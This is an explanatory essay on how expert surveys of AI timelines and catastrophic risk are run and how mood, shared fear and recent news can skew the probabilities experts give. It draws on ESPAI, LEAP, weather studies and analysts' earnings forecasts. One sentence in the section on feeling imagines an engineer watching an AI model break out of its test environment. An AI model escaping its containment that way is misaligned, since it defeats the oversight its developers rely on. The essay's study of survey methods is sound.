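# Designing expert surveys on AI timelines and risk to limit distortion by mood, recent events and dread

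## How are experts asked about AI's future, and how can feeling distort the answers?

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) experts collect judgments about things nobody can yet measure, mainly when AI will reach a given level of ability and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Researchers, economists, company staff and policy specialists answer them, and policymakers read the results because they have little other evidence. These surveys are a form of expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts when there is too little data to calculate them. Risk analysts have long used it for nuclear reactors and volcanoes.

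An elicited probability expresses a degree of belief as a number. An insurer can base the chance of a house fire on counts of past fires, but an AI researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance has no past cases to count. She means that, given everything she knows, extinction seems about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. Survey organisers can name a year and ask for the probability, or name a probability and ask for the year. An answer such as "a 50% chance by 2047" would not be proved wrong just because 2048 came without the AI in question.

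The central difficulty is scoring such answers. A weather forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can be tested by checking whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The arrival of human-level AI, however, is a single event, perhaps decades away, and people will probably still dispute its definition when it comes. Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score. Nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true, and if humanity reaches 2100 intact, forecasts of 5% and 0.1% will both look reasonable. Even many similar questions would help only slowly. Out of a hundred independent events, about two would happen if the right probability were 2% and about five if it were 5%, and chance can hide that difference. A feeling that pushed every answer in one direction could therefore go unnoticed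 for a very long time.

### The main surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of large one-off surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues answered the survey. They were about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people the team had written to, which was everyone whose contact details it could find. Respondents received $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the payment did not depend on accuracy (Grace 2025, *FAQ*). The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to accept.

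Grace and colleagues put most questions to a random fraction of the respondents, which let them ask more questions and try several versions of the same question. For dates, each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then averaged the curves.

A 15% response rate leaves room for self-selection, though a similar survey that was 53% larger had a response rate of only 4%. Grace's best evidence that enthusiasts do not drive the results comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This makes it hard to attribute the figure to a committed minority, but a feeling shared by most AI researchers could still have influenced it.

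The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, repeatedly surveys the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. For comparison, the Institute also recruited 60 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Panellists get five or six questions roughly every month, with background data and written rules for settling the outcome. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

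LEAP also has selection problems. About 28% of the responding experts had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct both imbalances and found that their main results barely changed.

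The accuracy prizes deserve a closer look, because they are the obvious remedy for careless or emotional answers. For yes-or-no questions the Institute uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Suppose an expert believes the probability is q and states p. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

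which is smallest when p = q, so honesty pays. For rare events it pays very little. An expert who believes 2% and states 5.3% adds about 0.001 to her expected penalty, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The prize also rewards her for stating what she believes; if dread has already raised the belief, an honest report will pass the error on. The most one can hope is that the prospect of a score makes her think harder beforehand.

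Many LEAP questions will eventually have an answer in public data. Where no data exist, the Institute plans to ask the panel on the due date for its best estimate of the true value. It is also considering methods that score each person's answer against other participants' answers, though it used none in the first three waves. Neither approach can catch an error that most of the panel shares, because both judge answers against the panel's own.

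An older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, had experts and superforecasters forecast catastrophes and debate their forecasts.

### What the experts currently answer

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarises LEAP's latest forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional (90th percentile) on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an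 80% probability, with a median year of 2047.

An expert who held exactly the median views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065. These figures are easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the following wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and reports the panel's forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Under rapid progress, the same experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size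 from any cause by 2100, so they see AI as the main danger of the century in that scenario. Only one of these scenarios can happen, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the others. A good record on ordinary questions does not guarantee accuracy on these conditional ones either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

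ESPAI's latest public results appear to be from 2023. The median respondent that year gave a 5% probability (the mean was 9%) to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon", and by January 2026 AI Impacts had published a reanalysis of the 2023 data but nothing from 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but this is a policy preference and can't be converted into a probability.

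In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety who were due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers released. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome in question | Median |
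|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | Published AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome, e.g. extinction, given machines that surpass people at every task | 5% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts from four fields | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, given slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts from four fields | The same, given rapid progress | 10% |
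| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The question is different in every row. A world in which humans survive but lose all control counts as a disaster in the question for the summit's attendees, but not in LEAP's. A pandemic that AI helps start and that kills a billion people counts in LEAP's question but might not count in the others. ESPAI's question has no time limit.

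The forecast dates give a cleaner comparison. The summit's attendees gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, about seventeen years before LEAP's median, although the surveys were only about two months apart. The summit's definition was in important ways harder to meet, since it required AI to do over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. LEAP's requirement that most panellists agree may add a few years, but hardly seventeen. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered, since people rarely attend such a summit unless they already believe that advanced AI is close and dangerous.

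How the question is posed matters at least as much for the risk figures. LEAP's median for 2100 rises fivefold when the scenario changes from slow to rapid progress, and its median for 2030 rises more than twelvefold. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 already assumes something close to the rapid scenario, so part of the gap between 2% and 25% is a disagreement about speed. Wording can also change the answers considerably, as when ESPAI's respondents expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116.

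Reporting can also misstate what experts were asked. In LEAP's first wave, panellists estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert can expect 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid progress" while being almost sure that it will not happen. The Institute revised its text after critics pointed this out, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

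### Where feeling comes in

Psychologists use the word affect for a feeling that something is good or bad, from a faint reaction to a strong emotion. Incidental affect has a cause unrelated to the question, such as gloom from bad weather or a quarrel at breakfast. Integral affect, such as fear of an AI catastrophe, comes from the thing the person is judging. Dread, one form of integral affect, is fear of hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and human extinction caused by AI fits that description fairly well.

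Incidental affect is easier to judge because its cause is unrelated to AI. If rain in Toronto lowers an expert's mood and this changes her forecast, the change is an error. Integral affect is harder to judge because the same good evidence can justify both fear and a high probability. An engineer who watches a model break out of its test environment may become frightened and also justifiably raise her estimate of the risk. Only the part of the change that the evidence does not support is distortion.

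It is difficult for people to tell whether their own worry comes from evidence or from feeling. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who does not count himself an expert on AI risk, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that climate change was until recently his "anxiety of choice", that he had thought much less about AI, and that he did not know how worried he ought to be. His level of worry may have depended more on how much he had thought about each risk than on the evidence, and he set out to examine the reasons.

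Forecasts are easier to assess when forecasters show their inputs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027; the most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecast because METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They plainly regard the matter as urgent, but a critic can dispute METR's estimate, or the step from it to the date, without asking how anyone felt.

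Calm forecasts can also be wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. LEAP's spring wave shows the same tendency to underestimate on a small scale. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. A survey organiser who adjusted every alarming answer downwards, assuming that alarm is emotional, would have made these forecasts worse.

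Groups that are gloomier about AI do not always give higher estimates of its risk. In LEAP, 42% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Yet the public's median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 is 35%, while the experts' is 62%. The most likely explanation is that the public expects less progress, and therefore fewer effects of every kind, including harm. Comparing groups therefore cannot measure how much emotion distorts their answers.

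Questions about concern don't measure probability. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought that AI-driven false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may cause concern because it is likely, disastrous, or both, and their data cannot separate the two. A respondent who feels dread may likewise confuse how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is when estimating a probability. Murphy and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people use surveys to express what they want to happen rather than what they expect.

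### A model of the error

It helps to write down the places where a distortion can enter:

reported log-odds = the answer the evidence supports + shared bias + personal bias + occasion noise

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 50% is 0, 10% is about −2.2 and 2% is about −3.9. The scale suits small probabilities, because a shift of fixed size multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and can never push an answer below 0% or above 100%. (A flat answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to replace it with some small number.)

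Shared bias is an error that pushes most respondents' answers in the same direction at the same time, as a frightening news story might. Personal bias is an error that one respondent makes consistently, such as a habitual pessimist's overestimates of risk. Occasion noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question on different days, without new evidence. The effects of passing moods count as occasion noise unless many respondents are in the same mood at once, in which case they are shared bias.

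Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 2%, and a shared fear adds 1 to everyone's log-odds. The odds at 2% are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.718, which gives 0.0555. That is a probability of 0.0555/1.0555, or about 5.3%. The same shift would turn 0.08% into 0.22%, 10% into 23% and 50% into 73%. For comparison, moving from slow to rapid progress in LEAP's forecasts for 2100 changes the log-odds by about 1.7. The shift of 1 is only an illustration, and the size of such shifts in practice is an empirical question.

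Surveying more people would not correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose personal biases have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, occasion noise has one of 0.5, and both average zero across people. With 100 respondents, the mean log-odds correspond to about 5.3%, with a 95% interval from 4.3% to 6.5%. With 2,778 respondents, as in ESPAI, the interval narrows to between 5.1% and 5.5%. Both intervals exclude the right answer, 2%, so the larger survey only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Taking the median would not help either, because adding the same amount to every answer shifts the median by that amount.

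The model's first term stands for the best reading of the evidence at the time, which can differ from what later happens, since an event with a 2% chance sometimes occurs. Because the evidence is so thin, sensible people will read it differently, and some of what the model counts as personal bias will be honest disagreement.

Different survey designs reveal different kinds of error. Asking the same person again after a few quiet days would reveal occasion noise. A person's record on settled questions can reveal their personal bias, provided that bias carries over to the questions that matter. Researchers can detect shared bias only by comparing forecasts with real outcomes, or by running an experiment that changes people's feelings but not the evidence. Hardly anyone has run such experiments on AI experts, so most of what researchers know about how feelings affect forecasts comes from other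 professionals, the public and laboratory volunteers.

The timing of the surveys gives some reason to take shared bias seriously. ESPAI's 2023 respondents all answered within about three weeks, and so did LEAP's in each of its spring and early summer waves, so each group had the same news fresh in mind. Every figure in the table predates September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that leading figures in the field backed a warning of human extinction that month, and that Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". An expert who read that before filling in a survey gained some evidence, because the opinion of well-informed colleagues is informative, but was quite possibly frightened as well.

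## Does a forecaster's mood change the forecast?

The standard explanation of how a passing mood could affect a forecast is mood-as-information, proposed by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. A person asked a question too broad to work out, such as how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, consults her feelings about it instead of listing everything relevant. But she can't separate her feelings by cause, so gloom left over from a rainy morning mixes with whatever the question evokes. Unless something reminds her of the rain, she takes all of the gloom as a reaction to the question and gives a lower answer.

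This last step makes the account testable. A rival explanation held that a sad mood brings back sad memories, which then make the judgment more negative. If so, pointing out the cause of the mood should change little, because the memories remain. If Schwarz and Clore were right, the effect should shrink or vanish, because the person stops treating the feeling as evidence. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall that they designed the first of their 1983 experiments to favour the rival explanation. Volunteers vividly recalled and described a happy or sad event to induce a mood, which also supplied the memories that the rival explanation required. All of them sat in an odd soundproof room, and the experimenters told some of them that it tended to make people tense. Volunteers who had recalled a sad event rated their lives as less satisfying, unless they had been told that the room made people tense.

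In the second experiment, which became much more famous, an interviewer phoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students reported being more satisfied on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer, who pretended to be calling from another city, first asked about the weather.

Later evidence weakens the weather result. According to Overcoming Bias' *Happy Weather*, Feddersen and colleagues found that rain, snow, temperature, humidity and wind had no effect on satisfaction in a large Australian household survey, and that satisfaction was only slightly higher on sunnier days. One objection to this replication is that its interviewers did not ask their question immediately after the weather had affected people's mood. The statistics blog Data Colada replies that the 1983 phone calls also came hours into a rainy or sunny day.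 It adds that answers varied less in the replication (a standard deviation of 1.52, against 1.69), which should have made a real effect easier to find.

One detail of the replication does fit mood-as-information. The slight effect of sunshine appeared when people rated their lives as a whole, but not when they rated their jobs, homes, health or free time. People know concrete things about their homes, so they have less need to consult a feeling. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes a sharper split, in which volunteers who had spent time in an unpleasant room rated their lives as worse but their own housing as better, presumably because it compared well with the room. Questions about the long-run future of humanity are very broad, so on this account mood should affect them more than a question about next year's benchmark scores.

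Weather may also be a poor way to study the effects of mood. *The mysterious inefficacy of weather* (Yarkoni, 2015) cites a study of 1,233 Germans in which weather had very small associations with negative feelings and none with positive ones, and another study of about 500 people that also found negligible associations. If weather correlates at 0.1 with mood, mood correlates at 0.3 with people's answers, and weather affects answers only through mood, then weather and answers correlate at 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A researcher would need about 8,700 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, far more than the 1983 phone survey had. The survey's failure to replicate is therefore weak evidence against an effect of mood on judgment.

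### From life satisfaction to probabilities

No one in these studies was asked for a probability. People's ratings of their own lives reflect taste as much as fact, and a mood might change those ratings without changing what people expect to happen.

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky ran a study closer to a risk survey in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, also from 1983. Volunteers read a short newspaper report of a tragic death and then estimated how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occur. The report raised their estimates even for risks that had little in common with the story. A story about a death from leukaemia did not affect estimates of cancer more than estimates of accidents, as Johnson and Tversky had expected it to. A happy story lowered estimates to a similar extent. Someone who reads about a fatal house fire before opening an AI survey might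 therefore give a higher risk of catastrophe.

*Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices* cites this work and a later study by Wright and Bower as evidence that happy people judge uncertain events more optimistically and sad people more pessimistically. In its own experiment, participants listened to happy music, sad music, random tones or nothing, and chose between real-money lotteries with known odds. Their choices changed with their mood in a way that suggests they weighted the same stated probabilities differently.

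Changing people's mood doesn't always change their judgment of risk. In one experiment in *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain*, films changed how viewers said they felt, but not how they judged avalanche risk or how much attention they paid to danger signs. One possible reason is that the danger signs were a more useful guide than their feelings.

Dividing moods into good and bad is also too crude. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fear and anger, both unpleasant and intense, move risk judgments in opposite directions. Frightened people gave more pessimistic estimates and avoided risks, while angry people gave more optimistic estimates and took more risks. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* summarizes their explanation, which is that each emotion carries an assessment of the situation that spills over into unrelated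 judgments. Fear comes with uncertainty and a lack of control, which make other hazards look threatening, while anger comes with certainty and a sense of control, which make them look manageable.

A survey organiser who knows that a respondent is upset still can't tell which way her answer has moved. If one AI researcher is anxious about a medical test result and another, equally upset, is furious with a landlord, Lerner and Keltner's finding suggests that the first will overestimate the risk of a catastrophe and the second will underestimate it. With equal numbers of each, a survey's median might hardly move, but the answers would spread out, and an analyst could mistake the spread for disagreement about AI.

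Studies of risk leave open whether feelings affect how people handle all probabilities or only those they care about, because a risk is unpleasant by definition. Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025) tested this in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*. Their 162 participants, many of them psychology students, looked at a jar of 90 blue and 10 yellow balls and estimated the chance of drawing particular sequences of three, with each ball returned before the next draw. The correct answer is 72.9% (0.9³) for three blues and 0.9% (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) for blue, yellow, yellow.

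The true gap between these two sequences is 72 percentage points, but participants put it at about 50 on average, because people tend to avoid extreme probabilities and in particular to overestimate small ones. Those who felt more in control (Abel and colleagues call this emotional dominance) avoided the extremes even more, and each extra standard deviation of dominance shrank the estimated gap by a further 5.7 points. This study shows only a correlation, so the team ran an experiment with 119 students. One group wrote about feeling angry, powerful and influential, and the other about feeling scared, weak and unimportant. The first group again gave less extreme probabilities than the second.

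If a sense of control raises estimates of rare events, as it did with the balls, then a frightened expert who feels powerless should give a lower probability for a rare catastrophe than a confident colleague. Lerner and Keltner's results suggest the frightened expert would give a higher one. Both processes may operate at once, and nobody has measured which is stronger for an event that is both rare and terrible. The participants in the ball study also greatly overestimated small probabilities, so people who work with probabilities every day may well behave differently.

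### Do professional forecasters do better?

Students who estimate the colours of balls have little at stake, but being right is part of a financial analyst's job, so analysts are a harder test of whether mood changes forecasts. Analysts at brokerage firms publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share, and each company later announces the true figure, so anyone can calculate the error. Researchers have usually looked for events that ought to change an analyst's mood without changing the company's prospects, rather than asking analysts how they felt.

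Cuculiza and colleagues (2021), in *Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts*, studied analysts' earnings forecasts made after terrorist attacks and mass shootings. Analysts who worked near an attack became more pessimistic than the consensus forecast. The effect was stronger for analysts closer to the attack and in places with little crime, where an attack presumably came as more of a shock. Some of this pessimism might have been reasonable, because an attack can harm the local economy. But the same analysts also turned relatively pessimistic around the first and second anniversaries of the attacks. An anniversary revives the feeling but provides hardly any news about next year's earnings, so this is the most persuasive evidence in the literature that feelings affect professional forecasts.

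Bad weather is milder and far more common. *Do Weather‐Induced Moods Affect the Processing of Earnings News?* (deHaan, Madsen and Piotroski, 2017) compares analysts who follow the same company but live in different cities. When the company announces its earnings, they all receive the same news on the same day, some in sunshine and some in rain, so the comparison removes any difference in the company or the news. According to a press report quoted in *The Impact of Bad Weather on Analysts* (Elfenbein, 2015), the study covered 636,000 observations of 5,456 analysts, and those in bad weather were 9% to 18% less likely to issue a forecast, recommendation or target price. Madsen told the University of Minnesota (2018) that those who did publish were on average slower and more pessimistic.

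It is less certain that mood is responsible. If weather barely changes how people feel, it's hard to see how gloom alone could make analysts 9% to 18% less active. Snow delays trains and closes schools, and an analyst who arrives late and distracted will publish less in any mood. Such disruptions don't explain the analysts' pessimism as easily.

The study with the most informative design concerns smog. Since 2009, companies listed on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange have had to disclose who visits them and when. *Air Pollution, Affect, and Forecasting Bias* (Dong, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) matched these records to the air quality in 105 Chinese cities and to 3,824 earnings forecasts that 726 analysts issued within 15 days of a visit. It measured optimism as the forecast minus the actual earnings per share, as a percentage of the share price. If a share costs 20 yuan and the company then earns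 1 yuan per share, a forecast of 1.40 yuan is too optimistic by 0.40/20, or 2%, which was about the average in the sample.

Analysts who visited on polluted days were less optimistic. A change from good air to severe pollution lowered the forecast by a little over 1 percentage point, which would reduce the example's 1.40 yuan to about 1.20. Such extremes are uncommon. A one-standard-deviation worsening in air quality lowered forecasts by about 0.17 points, or roughly 0.05 of the 3.49-point standard deviation in optimism. The main estimate is also statistically fragile, because in some versions of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level.

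Several checks make mood a plausible cause. Pollution five, seven or ten days before or after the visit did not predict the forecast. Executives did not use more negative words on smoggy days, so the analysts were probably not picking up gloom from the people they interviewed. The analysts also did not seem to be penalizing companies for polluting, since the effect was weaker for firms in highly polluting industries. The effect was clearest for forecasts issued within days of the visit and became insignificant when Dong and colleagues included forecasts from up to 30 days later, which fits a mood that fades. They are cautious about this last result, because an analyst who learned little on the visit might both wait longer to issue a forecast and ignore the visit when making it.

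Smog also makes people ill and tired, however. *Air pollution and analyst information production* reports that analysts exposed to the worst pollution were 14% less likely to revise their forecasts than those who worked in clean air, which could be due to headaches as easily as gloom. But Dong and colleagues found lower forecasts, which headaches would not obviously cause.

The effect was not significantly weaker among analysts with long experience, a good record or a place in a magazine's ranking of star analysts, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some benefit. The effect did disappear when analysts from rival brokerages visited on the same day. This could mean that a second opinion corrects for the effect of mood, but Dong and colleagues call that interpretation speculative.

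The evidence on sunshine is less consistent. Chaudhuri and Husser (2026) found that European analysts' forecasts from 1999 to 2018 were more optimistic and had larger errors on days when the local weather was sunny. In the Chinese data, neither sunshine nor any other weather had a detectable effect. Dong and colleagues suggest that smog as bad as China's may mask any effect of the weather. Some of the weather results may also be due to chance. Researchers can choose between sunshine, cloud, rain, pollution, daylight and holidays, and between several kinds of forecast, and journals are more likely to publish combinations that show an effect.

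### When gloom improves a forecast

A forecaster's mood can change a forecast for the better. Analysts are too optimistic on average, so anything that makes them gloomier moves the average forecast closer to the truth. Psychologists also expect a bad mood to help because it may warn people that something is wrong and make them think more carefully, while a good mood encourages shortcuts.

Chang and Hsu (2015), in *Mood and Analyst Optimism and Accuracy*, tried to separate mood's effect on optimism from its effect on accuracy. They compared forecasts for American companies issued in the weeks ending with Thanksgiving, Christmas or New Year's Day with forecasts from the rest of the year, using data from 1983 to 2014. Holiday forecasts were more optimistic by 16.8% of the average optimism, and their errors were larger by 18.5% of the average error. Comparing equally optimistic forecasts reduced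 the extra error by only about a sixth, which suggests that analysts were also less careful. The cause may have been hurry before a holiday rather than happiness, although Chang and Hsu found that analysts responded to company news as readily as in other weeks.

They also studied the opposite mood and found that forecasts were more pessimistic and more accurate in the five days after a disaster that killed at least 100 people without serious economic damage, especially among analysts who worked in the affected area. *Climatic Disasters and Distracted Analysts*, from the Fox School of Business, covers 22 major American disasters and reports that local analysts became less accurate for three months, apparently because they were distracted and repeated their old forecasts. Faralli found that analysts who had experienced extreme weather became more accurate, but attributes this to what they learned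 about climate risks rather than to mood. These findings may all be right, since the studies chose different disasters and followed the analysts for different lengths of time. But a disaster brings gloom, distraction and information at the same time, so a change in accuracy alone can't show which of them caused it.

*The Up Side of Being Down*, by Jannati, Khalaf and Nguyen, examines a longer-lasting kind of low mood. It uses forecasts from 1,754 users of Estimize, a website where professionals, students and amateurs forecast company earnings. In quarters when more Americans reported a diagnosis of depression, the users' errors were smaller, by about 3% of the average error for each standard deviation increase in the depression rate. The improvement came mainly from optimistic forecasts and from slower forecasters. But the study measured depression in the American population, not among the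 users, and its data span only about five years. Other changes over those quarters could have contributed, even though the team controlled for economic conditions and removed time trends.

These findings don't justify preferring gloomy AI experts. Pessimism makes analysts' forecasts more accurate because analysts tend to be too optimistic, which researchers know from checking many thousands of forecasts against outcomes. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so a mood that raised the typical expert's probability could make it more or less accurate.

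### From earnings forecasts to AI surveys

No published study appears to have measured AI forecasters' mood while they were forecasting, or changed it in an experiment. The evidence above comes from laboratory volunteers, the general public, financial analysts and a mix of users on a forecasting website. Any estimate of how much mood affects AI experts' forecasts therefore depends on how closely their task resembles an analyst's.

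AI timeline forecasts look more exposed to mood than analysts' earnings forecasts in several ways. An analyst forecasts the same few companies every quarter and soon finds out how wrong she was. An AI researcher who gives a date for human-level AI may never have answered such a question before and will not learn the result for years, if at all. The researcher also has to work from trends and arguments, without the accounts, sales figures and company guidance that an analyst can use. Dong and colleagues found that pollution had a much stronger effect on analysts' forecasts for more distant years, which "involve more guesswork and speculation" than those for the current year. The same pattern held among forecasts that one analyst made after a single visit, so differences between analysts or companies cannot explain it. Questions about AI in 2050 or 2100 call for more guesswork than any earnings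 forecast.

Career motives complicate the comparison between analysts and AI survey respondents. Analysts have reasons to publish forecasts that please the companies they cover, because friendly managers give them better access. Part of the apparent mood effect might therefore be a change in how much an analyst feels like flattering a company, rather than in what she privately expects. Most AI survey respondents have no client to please, so their answers would not show that part of the effect. They also have less to lose from a careless answer, and a researcher who spends fifteen minutes on a questionnaire has fewer chances to notice a mood than an analyst who spends days on a report.

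For a rough estimate, suppose that a bad mood moves AI experts' answers by the same fraction of their spread as pollution moved analysts' forecasts. Suppose also, as in the earlier illustration of the error model, that the standard deviation in log-odds is 1 for personal biases and 0.5 for occasion noise, which makes it about 1.1 for answers. An ordinary bad day, equivalent to air pollution one standard deviation worse, would then raise a probability of 2% to about 2.1%. A very bad day, equivalent to severe smog after clean air, would raise it to about 2.8%. A mood would need three times that effect in log-odds to raise 2% to 5.3%, and even that would be a smaller change than the one LEAP's panel made when the question assumed rapid instead of slow progress.

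The conversion could easily be off by a factor of two or three, because earnings forecasts are not probabilities and feelings can influence answers to AI questions more. Still, it suggests that ordinary moods are not the main problem with AI surveys.

For timelines, even the direction of mood's effect is unclear. Gloom makes bad outcomes seem likelier, but experts disagree about whether the early arrival of human-level AI would be bad. Gloom might lead a researcher who fears early arrival to forecast an earlier date, and one who hopes it will bring cures and prosperity to forecast a later one. Shared gloom is most likely to push answers in a single direction on questions about extinction, since almost everyone regards it as bad.

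Mood might also affect who responds. Analysts published less in bad weather, and researchers who receive a survey invitation on a bad day may delete it. ESPAI's response rate is low, so many researchers could be missing for this reason, and the effect would not show up in the answers collected.

### Separate moods and shared moods

Most moods have causes that differ between respondents, such as poor sleep, a newly accepted paper or the local weather, so their effects nearly cancel in the average of a large survey. If each respondent's mood independently adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds to their answer, the noise in the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of 0.5/√100, or 0.05. With the 2,778 respondents of ESPAI's 2023 wave, it would be below 0.01, which is too small to matter.

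The calculation changes if moods are even slightly alike. Let σ be the standard deviation of the mood noise in one answer, N the number of respondents and ρ the correlation between the moods of any two of them. The variance of the average is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but the first does not change. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below about 0.22 however many people answer, and an upward shift of that size turns 2% into 2.5%. Averaging 2,778 such respondents reduces the error from mood only as much as averaging five independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.01, too small for anyone to notice, they would be equivalent to only about 97.

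A pandemic could certainly give AI researchers around the world the same mood for reasons unrelated to AI. When Abel and colleagues ran their first study in March and April 2020, participants reported feeling worse and less in control than usual. A war or a financial crash might have the same effect, although both can also change how fast AI develops, so not all of the resulting change in forecasts would be error. Public holidays could also create a shared mood, at least within one country. Weather differs from city to city, so the weather studies are in this respect the least relevant to a global survey.

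A survey's timing determines how much forecasters' moods affect its results. A mood shared during the few weeks of ESPAI's 2023 wave would have affected most of the answers, and the data would not have revealed it. A temporary mood can fade between LEAP's monthly waves, but that helps only if the organisers repeat the same questions.

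## Do AI forecasts overreact to recent events?

Individual moods mostly cancel out in a large survey, but news about AI reaches nearly every respondent in the same week and could shift all their answers at once. Some of that shift may be justified, because news contains evidence. But a dramatic event also makes similar events easier to imagine, and people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called availability.

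Availability usually works well enough, since common events leave more examples in memory than rare ones, but it misleads people when their memories are a skewed sample. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, asked 143 American online workers how many people in the US die each year from each of 11 causes. Their median guess for homicide was 145,000, more than seven times the true figure of 19,362. For Alzheimer's disease it was 40,000, about a third of the true 116,103. Participants' own ratings of how much news coverage each cause receives had no effect on their estimates, and they overestimated deaths from complications of medical care by an even larger factor than homicides. Both results count against the obvious explanation that murders make the news and deaths from dementia mostly don't.

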